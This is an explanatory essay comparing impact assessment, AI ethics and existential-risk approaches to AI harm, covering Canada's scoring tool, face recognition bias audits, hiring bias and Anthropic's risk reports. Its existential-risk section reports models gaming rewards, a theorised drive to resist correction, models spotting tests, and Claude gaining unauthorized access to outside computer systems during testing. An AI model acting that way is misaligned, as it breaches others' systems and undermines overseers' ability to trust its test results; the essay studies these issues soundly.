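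The OECD describes HUDERIA as a general methodology combined with a set of adaptable tools. The Council of Europe's ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the tools a year later, according to *HUDERIA Méthodologie et modèle*. In human rights practice, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people suffer it and whether it can be undone, so a grave harm to a few people can take priority over a mild harm to many. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but HUDERIA is separate from the treaty and has no legal effect.

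ISO/IEC 42005:2025 offers guidance on when to assess an AI system, whom to involve and what to record, including foreseeable misuse. It sets no threshold that a system must meet, so a company that follows it can show that it looked for harm in a recognized way, but not that the harm is acceptable.

### A worked score

Canada's tool is the only one of these instruments with published rules that let a reader calculate a result. Its 65 risk questions fall into six areas. The table gives invented scores for the fraud software.

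| Area | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| **Total** | **169** | **90** |

The raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%. This puts the software at Level III, "high impact", which runs from 51% to 75%. The department then answers 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs 62 points:

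- With 61 mitigation points, the score stays at 90 / 169 = 53%, which is Level III.
- With 62 mitigation points, the score is (90 × 0.85) / 169 = 76.5 / 169 = 45%, which is Level II, "moderate impact".

A single point for something like a better complaints process can therefore lower the whole project by a level and reduce the human involvement that the rules require. Any system with cutoffs has cases like this. The deduction also has limits, since a project with a raw score of 169 would still be at Level IV, the highest, after losing 15%.

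The total is a sum of weighted answers, and does not multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about the system's effects on people and the environment. Under the tool's instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a project can look safer when the department knows less about it.

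The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* report a low raw score of 30, with no deduction, for a system that helps manage claims work. This put the system at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify the people concerned.

### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

A department's impact assessment form records measures such as an error rate or a number of points, rather than harms such as a claimant losing a home because a payment stopped. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues examine this gap in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that an "impact" is a construct that lets organizations identify harm and act on it, and that each field develops its own by negotiating what to count, who counts it and who can demand changes. Airport planners, for example, use decibels to stand in for lost sleep. They also warn that assessments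 of algorithms may end up using measures that are convenient for organizations but remote from what people experience.

Canada's tool has changed in ways that fit this account. An earlier version had one question about the system itself, worth no points. The current version has nine, worth up to 17 points, so the same software can now receive more points without having become riskier.

Assessors have good reason to use proxies, because nobody can measure a harm that has not happened yet, and an official comparing two designs needs something to compare. But this does not justify any particular proxy, so it matters who can object to the choice. In most proposals, a developer reports to a regulator. In a later paper, *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that the public must also be able to hold the regulator to account, as people do when they challenge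 an environmental assessment in court. Otherwise, the regulator's standards tend to drift toward the developer's.

Such challenges are difficult when the harm comes from an algorithm. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, was able to sue in 2021 over the department's use of facial recognition because he had been harmed personally. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, such harm can come from biased data about many people, and US law offers no way to demand that a developer discard that data. Developers also have a reason not to look for problems, since they can be liable for dangers they knew about.

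In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst points out that regulators depend on the developer's cooperation because only the developer has the knowledge to assess its system. Employees then interpret the duty to assess impacts in light of their company's existing priorities, mainly profit and avoiding lawsuits. They can end up assessing what the company could defend in court rather than who might suffer. Two companies might therefore report different risks for similar systems, even when they complete the same form.

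Selbst still supports assessments, even if they change few products at first, because legislators could learn from companies' records how the industry works, and the habit of keeping records might gradually change the industry's culture. Some practitioners are trying to prevent empty compliance. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote a guide to Article 27 for this purpose, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*.

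### Evidence from a classroom

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied whether completing an impact assessment form changes how people see a system. In March 2023, they asked 38 university students with some training in machine learning to assess an imaginary AI model that could hold realistic video conversations. The students worked in randomly assigned teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Half the teams assessed the model as a general-purpose product, and half as a tool for first-round job interviews. Each team used one of three forms, from the Canadian government, the US Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise, all within an 80-minute class.

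Half of the participants changed their answer about which value was most urgent to address. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, while their average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also assigned machine learning experts more responsibility for dealing with harm, and more of them suggested practical remedies.

The students' new concerns depended partly on the form they used. Five students who used Microsoft's form, which explicitly mentioned stereotyping, added stereotyping to their top concerns, and no student with another form did. Several who used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18, became worried about children. The model's capabilities were the same for everyone, so this is direct, though small-scale, evidence that a method can influence which risks people report. Some of the disagreement between professional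 communities could arise in the same way.

The model's intended use also mattered. Students who assessed the interview tool more often put fairness first, while those who assessed the general-purpose product more often chose safety or human autonomy. This looks more like a substantive difference, because a hiring tool and a general-purpose chatbot can harm people in different ways.

Johnson and Heidari did not test for statistical significance, and they present their numbers as suggestive. Every team completed a form, so some of the change may have come from discussing the product with classmates. The students also faced no pressure from an employer or a launch date. Some of them spotted a weakness that Selbst would recognize. One objected that Canada's form gave credit for having a procedure without specifying what the procedure should contain.

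The study measured opinions, and there is very little evidence on whether assessments of AI change decisions. Canada's rules could help produce some. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so researchers could compare the two versions. But the published result is the second version, and some changes would have happened during development anyway. A stronger study would also compare the assessed systems with similar unassessed ones.

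### General-purpose models and combined effects

Students who assessed the general-purpose product found that parts of all three forms did not fit it. One said the Canadian form seemed designed for someone who both creates a model and applies it in a particular field. The form has a section on the decision the system will support, but a general-purpose model may support thousands. Johnson and Heidari conclude that such models may need their own kind of assessment.

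Assessment is difficult partly because whoever is responsible for it may lack knowledge that others have. A developer knows how it trained a model but not everything customers will do with it, while a benefits office knows its claimants but may be unable to examine the model. Article 27 gives the duty to the deployer, who relies on information from the provider. Canada's directive gives it to the official in charge of one program. The deployer and the official could both do their work properly even if no one had studied the model's effects across all its uses.

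Separate assessments can also miss cumulative effects. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten will reject a given qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it treats the applicant identically each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's assessment would show the same 10% error rate in both cases, although in the second case all ten employers would reject the same tenth of qualified applicants.

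Catastrophic effects raise further problems. Assessors predict from experience with similar projects, and they have no such experience of an unprecedented disaster. Some of the scenarios that worry the existential risk community begin inside a developer's laboratory, but Canada's directive excludes systems in test environments, and Article 27 applies when a deployer first uses a system. A points scale also has a highest level. In Canada this is Level IV, so a system that might kill millions could get the same rating as one that might cut off thousands of people's benefits by mistake.

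Assessors can reply that their field has dealt with similar problems. A 2001 EU directive requires strategic assessments of whole plans and programs, such as those for energy or transport. Assessors also study how several dams will together affect a river. From 1986 to 2025, US environmental rules required federal agencies to consider catastrophic effects even when they were unlikely, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Canada already requires departments to update their assessments when systems change after approval.

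These are reasonable precedents, and they suggest that assessment can extend beyond a single project. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks. However, the wider environmental assessments relied on authorities with power over the whole plan or river. An official who learns that a fifth dam would dry out a wetland may be able to refuse the permit, but no comparable authority decides how many employers may rely on the same hiring model.

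## How AI ethics researchers define and rank harm

AI ethics researchers tend to start with people whom a system has already harmed and trace the harm back to the decisions behind it, whereas impact assessors start with a project and work out whom it might harm. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) says that AI ethics research gained momentum when AI in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm.

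This history shapes the field's answers to the five comparison questions. AI ethics researchers hold that harm falls mainly on groups that already face discrimination or have little power. They see this harm as happening now and often continuing an older injustice. Their evidence comes from audits of working systems, documented cases and testimony from the people affected. They prioritize documented harm over predicted harm, and harm to people with little power over harm to people who can protect themselves. They believe the companies that build AI and the institutions that use it have the main duty to act, and that legislators should hold them to it.

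### The social system around a model

The field's central causal claim, which researchers call a sociotechnical explanation, is that harm comes from the social system around a model as well as from the model itself. That system includes the data, the workers who label it, the companies that own the model and the organizations that decide where to use it. For example, even if the US health algorithm that relied on past spending had predicted spending perfectly, it would have underestimated what Black patients needed.

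If the model were the only cause, a better model would solve the problem. Research on face analysis can be used to check this because it covers both the software and how people use it.

### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In two face datasets that researchers used to test such programs, 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could do badly on darker skin without anyone noticing. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type.

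| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company could have advertised accuracy of around 90%, even though darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the sample, accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Several African parliaments published lower-quality images, which might have explained this pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photographs were sharp and consistent, and found the same pattern. They left open causes other than skin color itself, since darker skin may go together with facial features or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

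The companies named in the audit later updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, according to a 2019 follow-up that *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes. This is good evidence that a public audit can change a product. But more accurate programs still left out some people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites research in which commercial face analysis services did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. Adding photographs to the training data does not solve the second problem, because non-binary people's genders are not among the possible answers.

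### Police face searches in Britain

British police use face recognition software to compare photographs of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested this software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. A search counted as a false positive if the person was not in the database but the software returned someone with a similarity score above a set threshold.

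At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software missed about 8% of the people who were in the database, compared with almost none without a threshold.

The group with the most errors was much the same as in 2018, although recognizing a person is a different task from guessing their gender. The software was also out of date, and its maker told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The test therefore measured the software police were using rather than the best the technology could do.

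Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of too few leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That drop includes both false matches avoided and correct ones lost, so it does not show how much useful evidence the police gave up. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

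The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test relies on human checks to protect the public. A trained user and an investigator must both review each match, and the investigator must look for other evidence. The government also announced a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes Guardian coverage, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

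Police can also cause unequal harm through whom they choose to scan. In 2025, officers in South Wales used a different program on their phones to check the faces of 271 people. Ethnic minority people were 24% of those selected, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). This imbalance would remain even if the software had the same error rates for every group.

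### Bias in newer hiring models

An audit of one generation of AI can be a poor guide to the next. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of invented applications for real US jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, advanced applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, compared with 1.6 points in a field experiment with human recruiters at large US companies.

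Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favored Black-sounding names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and two weakly favored them. The other four showed no significant gap between Black- and White-sounding names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods caused the change, though they did not test this directly. They consider a preference in either direction unfair.

The models had to answer yes or no without written reasoning, and no recruiter reviewed the answers. An employer may use different instructions, add other filters or ignore the model's output, so these gaps do not show who would get a job. Johnson makes a general case for evaluating generative AI together with the people and institutions that use it.

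### Why a low average can still be unacceptable

Suppose, with an invented mix of cases, that police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in their database. Of these, 9,500 are for White people and 500 are for Black women. At the rates measured with a threshold of 0.8, the expected numbers of false positives are:

- White people: 9,500 × 0.0004 = 3.8
- Black women: 500 × 0.099 = 49.5

The average false positive rate is about 0.5%, but 93% of the false positives come from the 5% of searches that are for Black women. The risk falls on people whose custody photographs wrongly appear in the results, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that some groups may appear more often than others.

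AI ethics researchers have reasons to reject this rate even if the searches solve enough crimes that someone who ranks risks by total harm might accept it. People in heavily policed groups are likely to face the same error repeatedly, and many cannot afford a lawyer to fight it. Unequal treatment may also wrong people even if the police clear them within minutes. However, the priority rule does not specify how many crimes may go unsolved for the sake of equal treatment, and people who accept the rule can disagree about the limit.

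Giving priority to documented harm creates another difficulty. The institutions that cause harm often keep the records, so a harm can seem speculative only because nobody recorded it. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. A campaigner from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, told the Guardian that police do not log their use of the technology.

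### Fairness, power and principles

AI ethics has several strands that would judge the same product differently, though outsiders often merge them. One example is a program that guesses gender from a face. Technical fairness researchers would measure its errors by group and try to close the gaps by rebalancing the data, changing how the model learns or adjusting its outputs. Scholars who study power would ask who profits from sorting people by gender, and whether anyone should sell the program. Ethicists who work from principles would check it against values such as privacy, transparency and accountability, and might object that people should state their own gender.

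Technical fairness research grew out of data mining and gained attention after the news organization ProPublica investigated racial inequality in software that US courts used for pretrial detention decisions. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) identifies inequality as the central risk for fairness research and extinction as the central risk for AI safety. Fairness methods give engineers practical steps to take, but engineers can also use them to refine a product that should not exist. Researchers who study power can challenge the product itself, though they rarely tell engineers what to build instead. Ethical principles are easy to agree on, and a company can endorse them without changing anything.

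### From audits to refusal

Audits are the field's best-known remedy, and some governments now require them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain bias audits. Most audits examine only the software. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), from MCTD, a research center at the University of Cambridge, instead gives outsiders a way to judge whether police use face recognition ethically and legally.

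Documentation makes audits easier. Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to publish the demographic makeup of their training and test data, and to report accuracy for each subgroup. Participation gives affected people a say in what to measure and whether to go ahead. It is more common in AI ethics than in AI safety. But Bo and colleagues say its rigor varies, and warn against "human-washing", or consulting people for show.

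Rights of appeal take two forms. With recourse, a rejected applicant learns what would change the result, such as paying off a debt. Contestability lets people dispute the decision itself, which matters more to someone whom software has mistaken for another person, because they have nothing to change. Liability makes companies pay for harm. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software to most of the largest US companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether Workday discriminated.

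Some researchers and campaigners would refuse to build or use certain systems at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Regulators have occasionally imposed temporary bans. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a US retailer whose false matches led to the search of an 11-year-old girl, and whose false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators banned the retailer from using the technology in its stores for five years. The British government has chosen to regulate police use instead. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces new laws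 and an independent watchdog.

These remedies can work against each other. An audit that leads to more accurate face recognition is a success for people who want equal error rates, but it may make matters worse for those who oppose mass surveillance, because police will find the improved software easier to defend.

### The case against existential risk claims

Many AI ethics researchers reject claims that AI could cause human extinction, or refuse to prioritize them. Some criticize the evidence for these claims. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini argued in a 2023 article that people who call AI an extinction risk need to explain how extinction could happen. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) cites his article alongside complaints about faulty comparisons with nuclear weapons and about claims that leave out uncertainty.

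People who warn of extinction can reply that a rule accepting only documented harm would exclude any unprecedented catastrophe without examining it. People in the safety camp also complain that critics dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering whether developers could turn them into autonomous agents. The first argument is enough to reject a demand for past cases, but those who warn of extinction still have to supply the mechanism Cristianini asked for.

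Other criticisms concern ideology. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves great moral weight. They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to eugenics. Emily Bender also criticizes the safety camp's concerns, suggesting that elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them.

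Members of these movements object that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas. More importantly, the origin of a belief does not show whether it is false. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that people from the political left and right and from many demographic groups take uncontrollable AI seriously. The criticism is more persuasive as an explanation of whose views get heard. Bo and colleagues cite Gebru and Torres among scholars who say that the field's ties to these movements produced uniform thinking and excluded other views. If so, mistakes in the arguments for extinction risk could go uncorrected for longer.

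The remaining criticism is that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and can help them steer regulation. In 2023, the editorial board of Nature criticized talk of a future AI doomsday, partly because it could feed an arms race. That same year, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson accused OpenAI of spreading disinformation about regulation to avoid being regulated.

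But a warning can be true even if it profits companies. Some of the people who give it also ask for measures that would cost those companies money, such as the training pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, some critics ask the safety camp only to acknowledge that its warnings help companies, whether or not the danger is real. None of this settles the distraction hypothesis, which is about where attention goes.

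### Turning justice into engineering requirements

Engineers can make the opposite complaint about AI ethics, that they can't tell from a call for justice what to build. Andrus and colleagues note that even precise definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose software checks 100 benefit claims from each of two groups, with 20 fraudulent claims in group A and 10 in group B. In both groups, it catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claims.

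- Group A: 16 correct flags and 8 wrong ones, so 67% of flags are correct.
- Group B: 8 correct flags and 9 wrong ones, so 47% of flags are correct.

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable for someone in group B. Making flags equally reliable would require different error rates, unless the software made no mistakes or the groups had the same rate of fraud. Engineering can't determine which kind of equality matters more.

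The British police test shows that engineers can still turn part of the demand into a requirement. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if its performance does not differ between groups, if any difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference has no consequences for people in actual use. A laboratory can test the first two conditions, but the third requires it to consider how police use the results. A small test may fail to detect a real difference, so a biased system could pass. The British test also covered only the algorithm, not the officers who later misunderstood what a match meant.

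Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, most of whom they recruited through a conference that brings the two fields together. Technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less than others did, but several technical interviewees criticized their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single number. Because the interviewees volunteered, they were probably more sympathetic than most researchers to work with human subjects.

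Some demands of AI ethics, such as a right to sue or a ban on a product, are not meant as engineering requirements. But when software needs a setting, someone has to make the moral choice, even without agreement on what justice requires. British police chiefs made that choice when they restored the lower threshold, and the public learned of it more than a year later.

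## How the existential risk community reasons about catastrophe

The existential risk community answers Cristianini's question about how extinction could happen with an argument about future AI systems, supported by some evidence from current ones. Its members believe humanity could never recover from losing control of future systems, and this belief shapes how they compare dangers.

People in the existential risk community worry about harm to humanity as a whole, and many of them count future generations as part of humanity. The harm could come within a few years or much later, but it would be permanent. Because nobody can observe it in advance, they accept theoretical arguments, forecasts and tests of current models as evidence. They rank risks by likelihood and severity, and give priority to those whose harm nobody could undo. They think the duty to act falls mainly on the few companies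 that build the most capable models and on governments, which may have to act together.

### The argument in four steps

Harding and Kirk-Giannini outline a common form of the argument, which owes much to Bostrom. It starts from the claim that AI systems may come to exceed human ability at most tasks and may also gain agency, meaning the ability to pursue distant goals through long sequences of actions without supervision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI is already surpassing people in one field after another.

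The next claim is that these systems may have goals their developers did not intend. Developers reward certain behavior in training rather than writing goals into a modern model, and this can go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the reward doesn't match what they want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. In other cases the reward is right, but the program learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that always stood at the end of a level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

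The community also argues that many different goals would give an AI system reasons to gain resources and resist correction, because money and computers help with almost any task and a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence, and it does not require the system to be conscious or to hate people.

Finally, the loss would be permanent. A system able to take control from people could probably also stop them from taking it back, and if people went extinct, nobody would be left to try.

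Each claim assumes the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the four a 90% chance arrives at 66% for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 50% arrives at 6%. The claim about power is probably the easiest to doubt, because a model could have a reason to seek power and still not seek it. It might have only narrow goals that end with each task, or training might teach it to accept correction.

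### Why permanence changes the calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. A research program could cut that chance by a tenth, which is 1 in 10,000. The same money would certainly save one million people from a disease. The expected benefit of the research depends on whose lives count:

- The eight billion people alive now: 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives
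- Those people and 100 billion who would otherwise live in the future: 0.0001 × 108 billion = 10.8 million lives

The disease program is better if we count only the lives of people alive today, and the AI research is better if we also count future generations. A disaster that killed half of humanity would be terrible, but the survivors could still have descendants, which extinction rules out. People who think that nobody is harmed by never being born will count only the people alive today.

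The permanence of extinction also matters to people who are concerned only with those alive today. Airlines became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed later aircraft in response. Nobody could learn from an extinction this way, so a policy of waiting for evidence and then correcting mistakes would fail in the case that matters most.

### How improbable must a catastrophe be before anyone can ignore it?

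The philosopher Huw Price defends a rule of risk management in *Big bang, low bar* (2024): the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a disaster that causes a loss of *L*, measured in the same units, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is greater than *C/L*, a threshold that falls as *L* grows.

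Price uses commercial aviation as a benchmark. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year work out to one accident in roughly 12 million flights, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It is crude because a plane crash kills hundreds of people, while extinction would kill billions. If a flight carries 150 people and a crash kills them all, AI would match the flight's expected deaths at a probability of extinction of about two in a million billion. It is also unclear from the comparison whether the limit applies to each new model, each year or the whole future of AI.

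Price criticizes dismissals of existential risk like Nature's 2023 editorial, which called talk of it fearmongering, but does not claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Price argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would do far more harm than wrongly investigating one. This is a good reason to investigate but a weaker reason to stop AI development, because stopping could do much more harm than investigating, including deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

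One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that tiny probabilities of vast outcomes could dominate every decision. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a vast reward tomorrow. However unlikely the promise is to be true, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. In the same way, anyone who imagines enough future people can justify almost any precaution. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general but replies that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

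That reply depends on the experts' estimates, which have no frequency data behind them because nobody can count how often civilizations build superintelligence and survive. Price answers that decision-makers often have to rely on expert judgment, and gives the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. But they knew the hardware and had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. People who estimate the risk from superintelligence have no such experience, so their estimates could be far too high or far too low. This is a reason to distrust any precise figure, including one close to zero.

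### Evidence from current models

Forecasters in the community look at how fast AI is improving, and especially at whether it can speed up its own development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that skills useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. One difficulty is that fewer test questions are still hard for the models. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name.

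Researchers also test whether models behave in ways the theory predicts, and some evidence has come from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

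The mistake in the setup explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic had earlier played down the models' part. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists among critics' complaints a letter in which the company told Congress that the misconfiguration was a better explanation than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that position.

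These incidents are good evidence that a model can pursue a task in ways its developers did not want. They are weaker evidence that models seek power, because a model that breaks into a computer to finish a test may have no use for that computer afterward.

Even researchers who take loss of control seriously say that evidence about the risk is hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of this risk is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model can score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. Cotra worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before the companies make claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

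### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic began publishing overall judgments of this risk in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

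Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behavior and is unknown to the company. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Much therefore depends on whether Anthropic would have noticed the problem. The report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behavior during tests weaker evidence.

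METR examined this reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

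This reassurance is fragile because it depends on limits on capability that Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove. It also falls far short of Price's benchmark, because the "low" rating has no number attached and the evidence behind it could not distinguish a risk of one in 10 million from one in a thousand.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or censored their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a later study, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on those points.

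Earlier in the year, METR had also accepted a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low, but criticized the company for relying on a small staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

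### Alignment, thresholds and audits

Technical alignment research tries to give models the goals their developers intend. This becomes harder when supervisors lack the knowledge to check a model's answers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a proposed solution called debate, in which one AI system defends its answer against another's challenges, and a person who could not have checked the answer alone judges the result. Researchers can test such methods on tasks where the supervisor lacks the knowledge to check the model's answer but an expert can check the outcome afterward. They still have to assume that the methods will also work on tasks for which no expert exists.

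Capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. They let development continue until a specific danger appears, but someone has to recognize when a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies can also change their promises. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, as reported by Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic's current policy drops the company's earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

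Outside audits address the conflict of interest that arises when a company judges its own models. They are much like the reviews that impact assessors recommend, except that METR's reviews consider both what a model might do when the company itself uses it and what customers might do with it.

### The November 2026 proposals

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed ways to slow or limit AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. He instead proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place independent evaluators inside companies. The laws would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement,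 and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company called this a substantial delay in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

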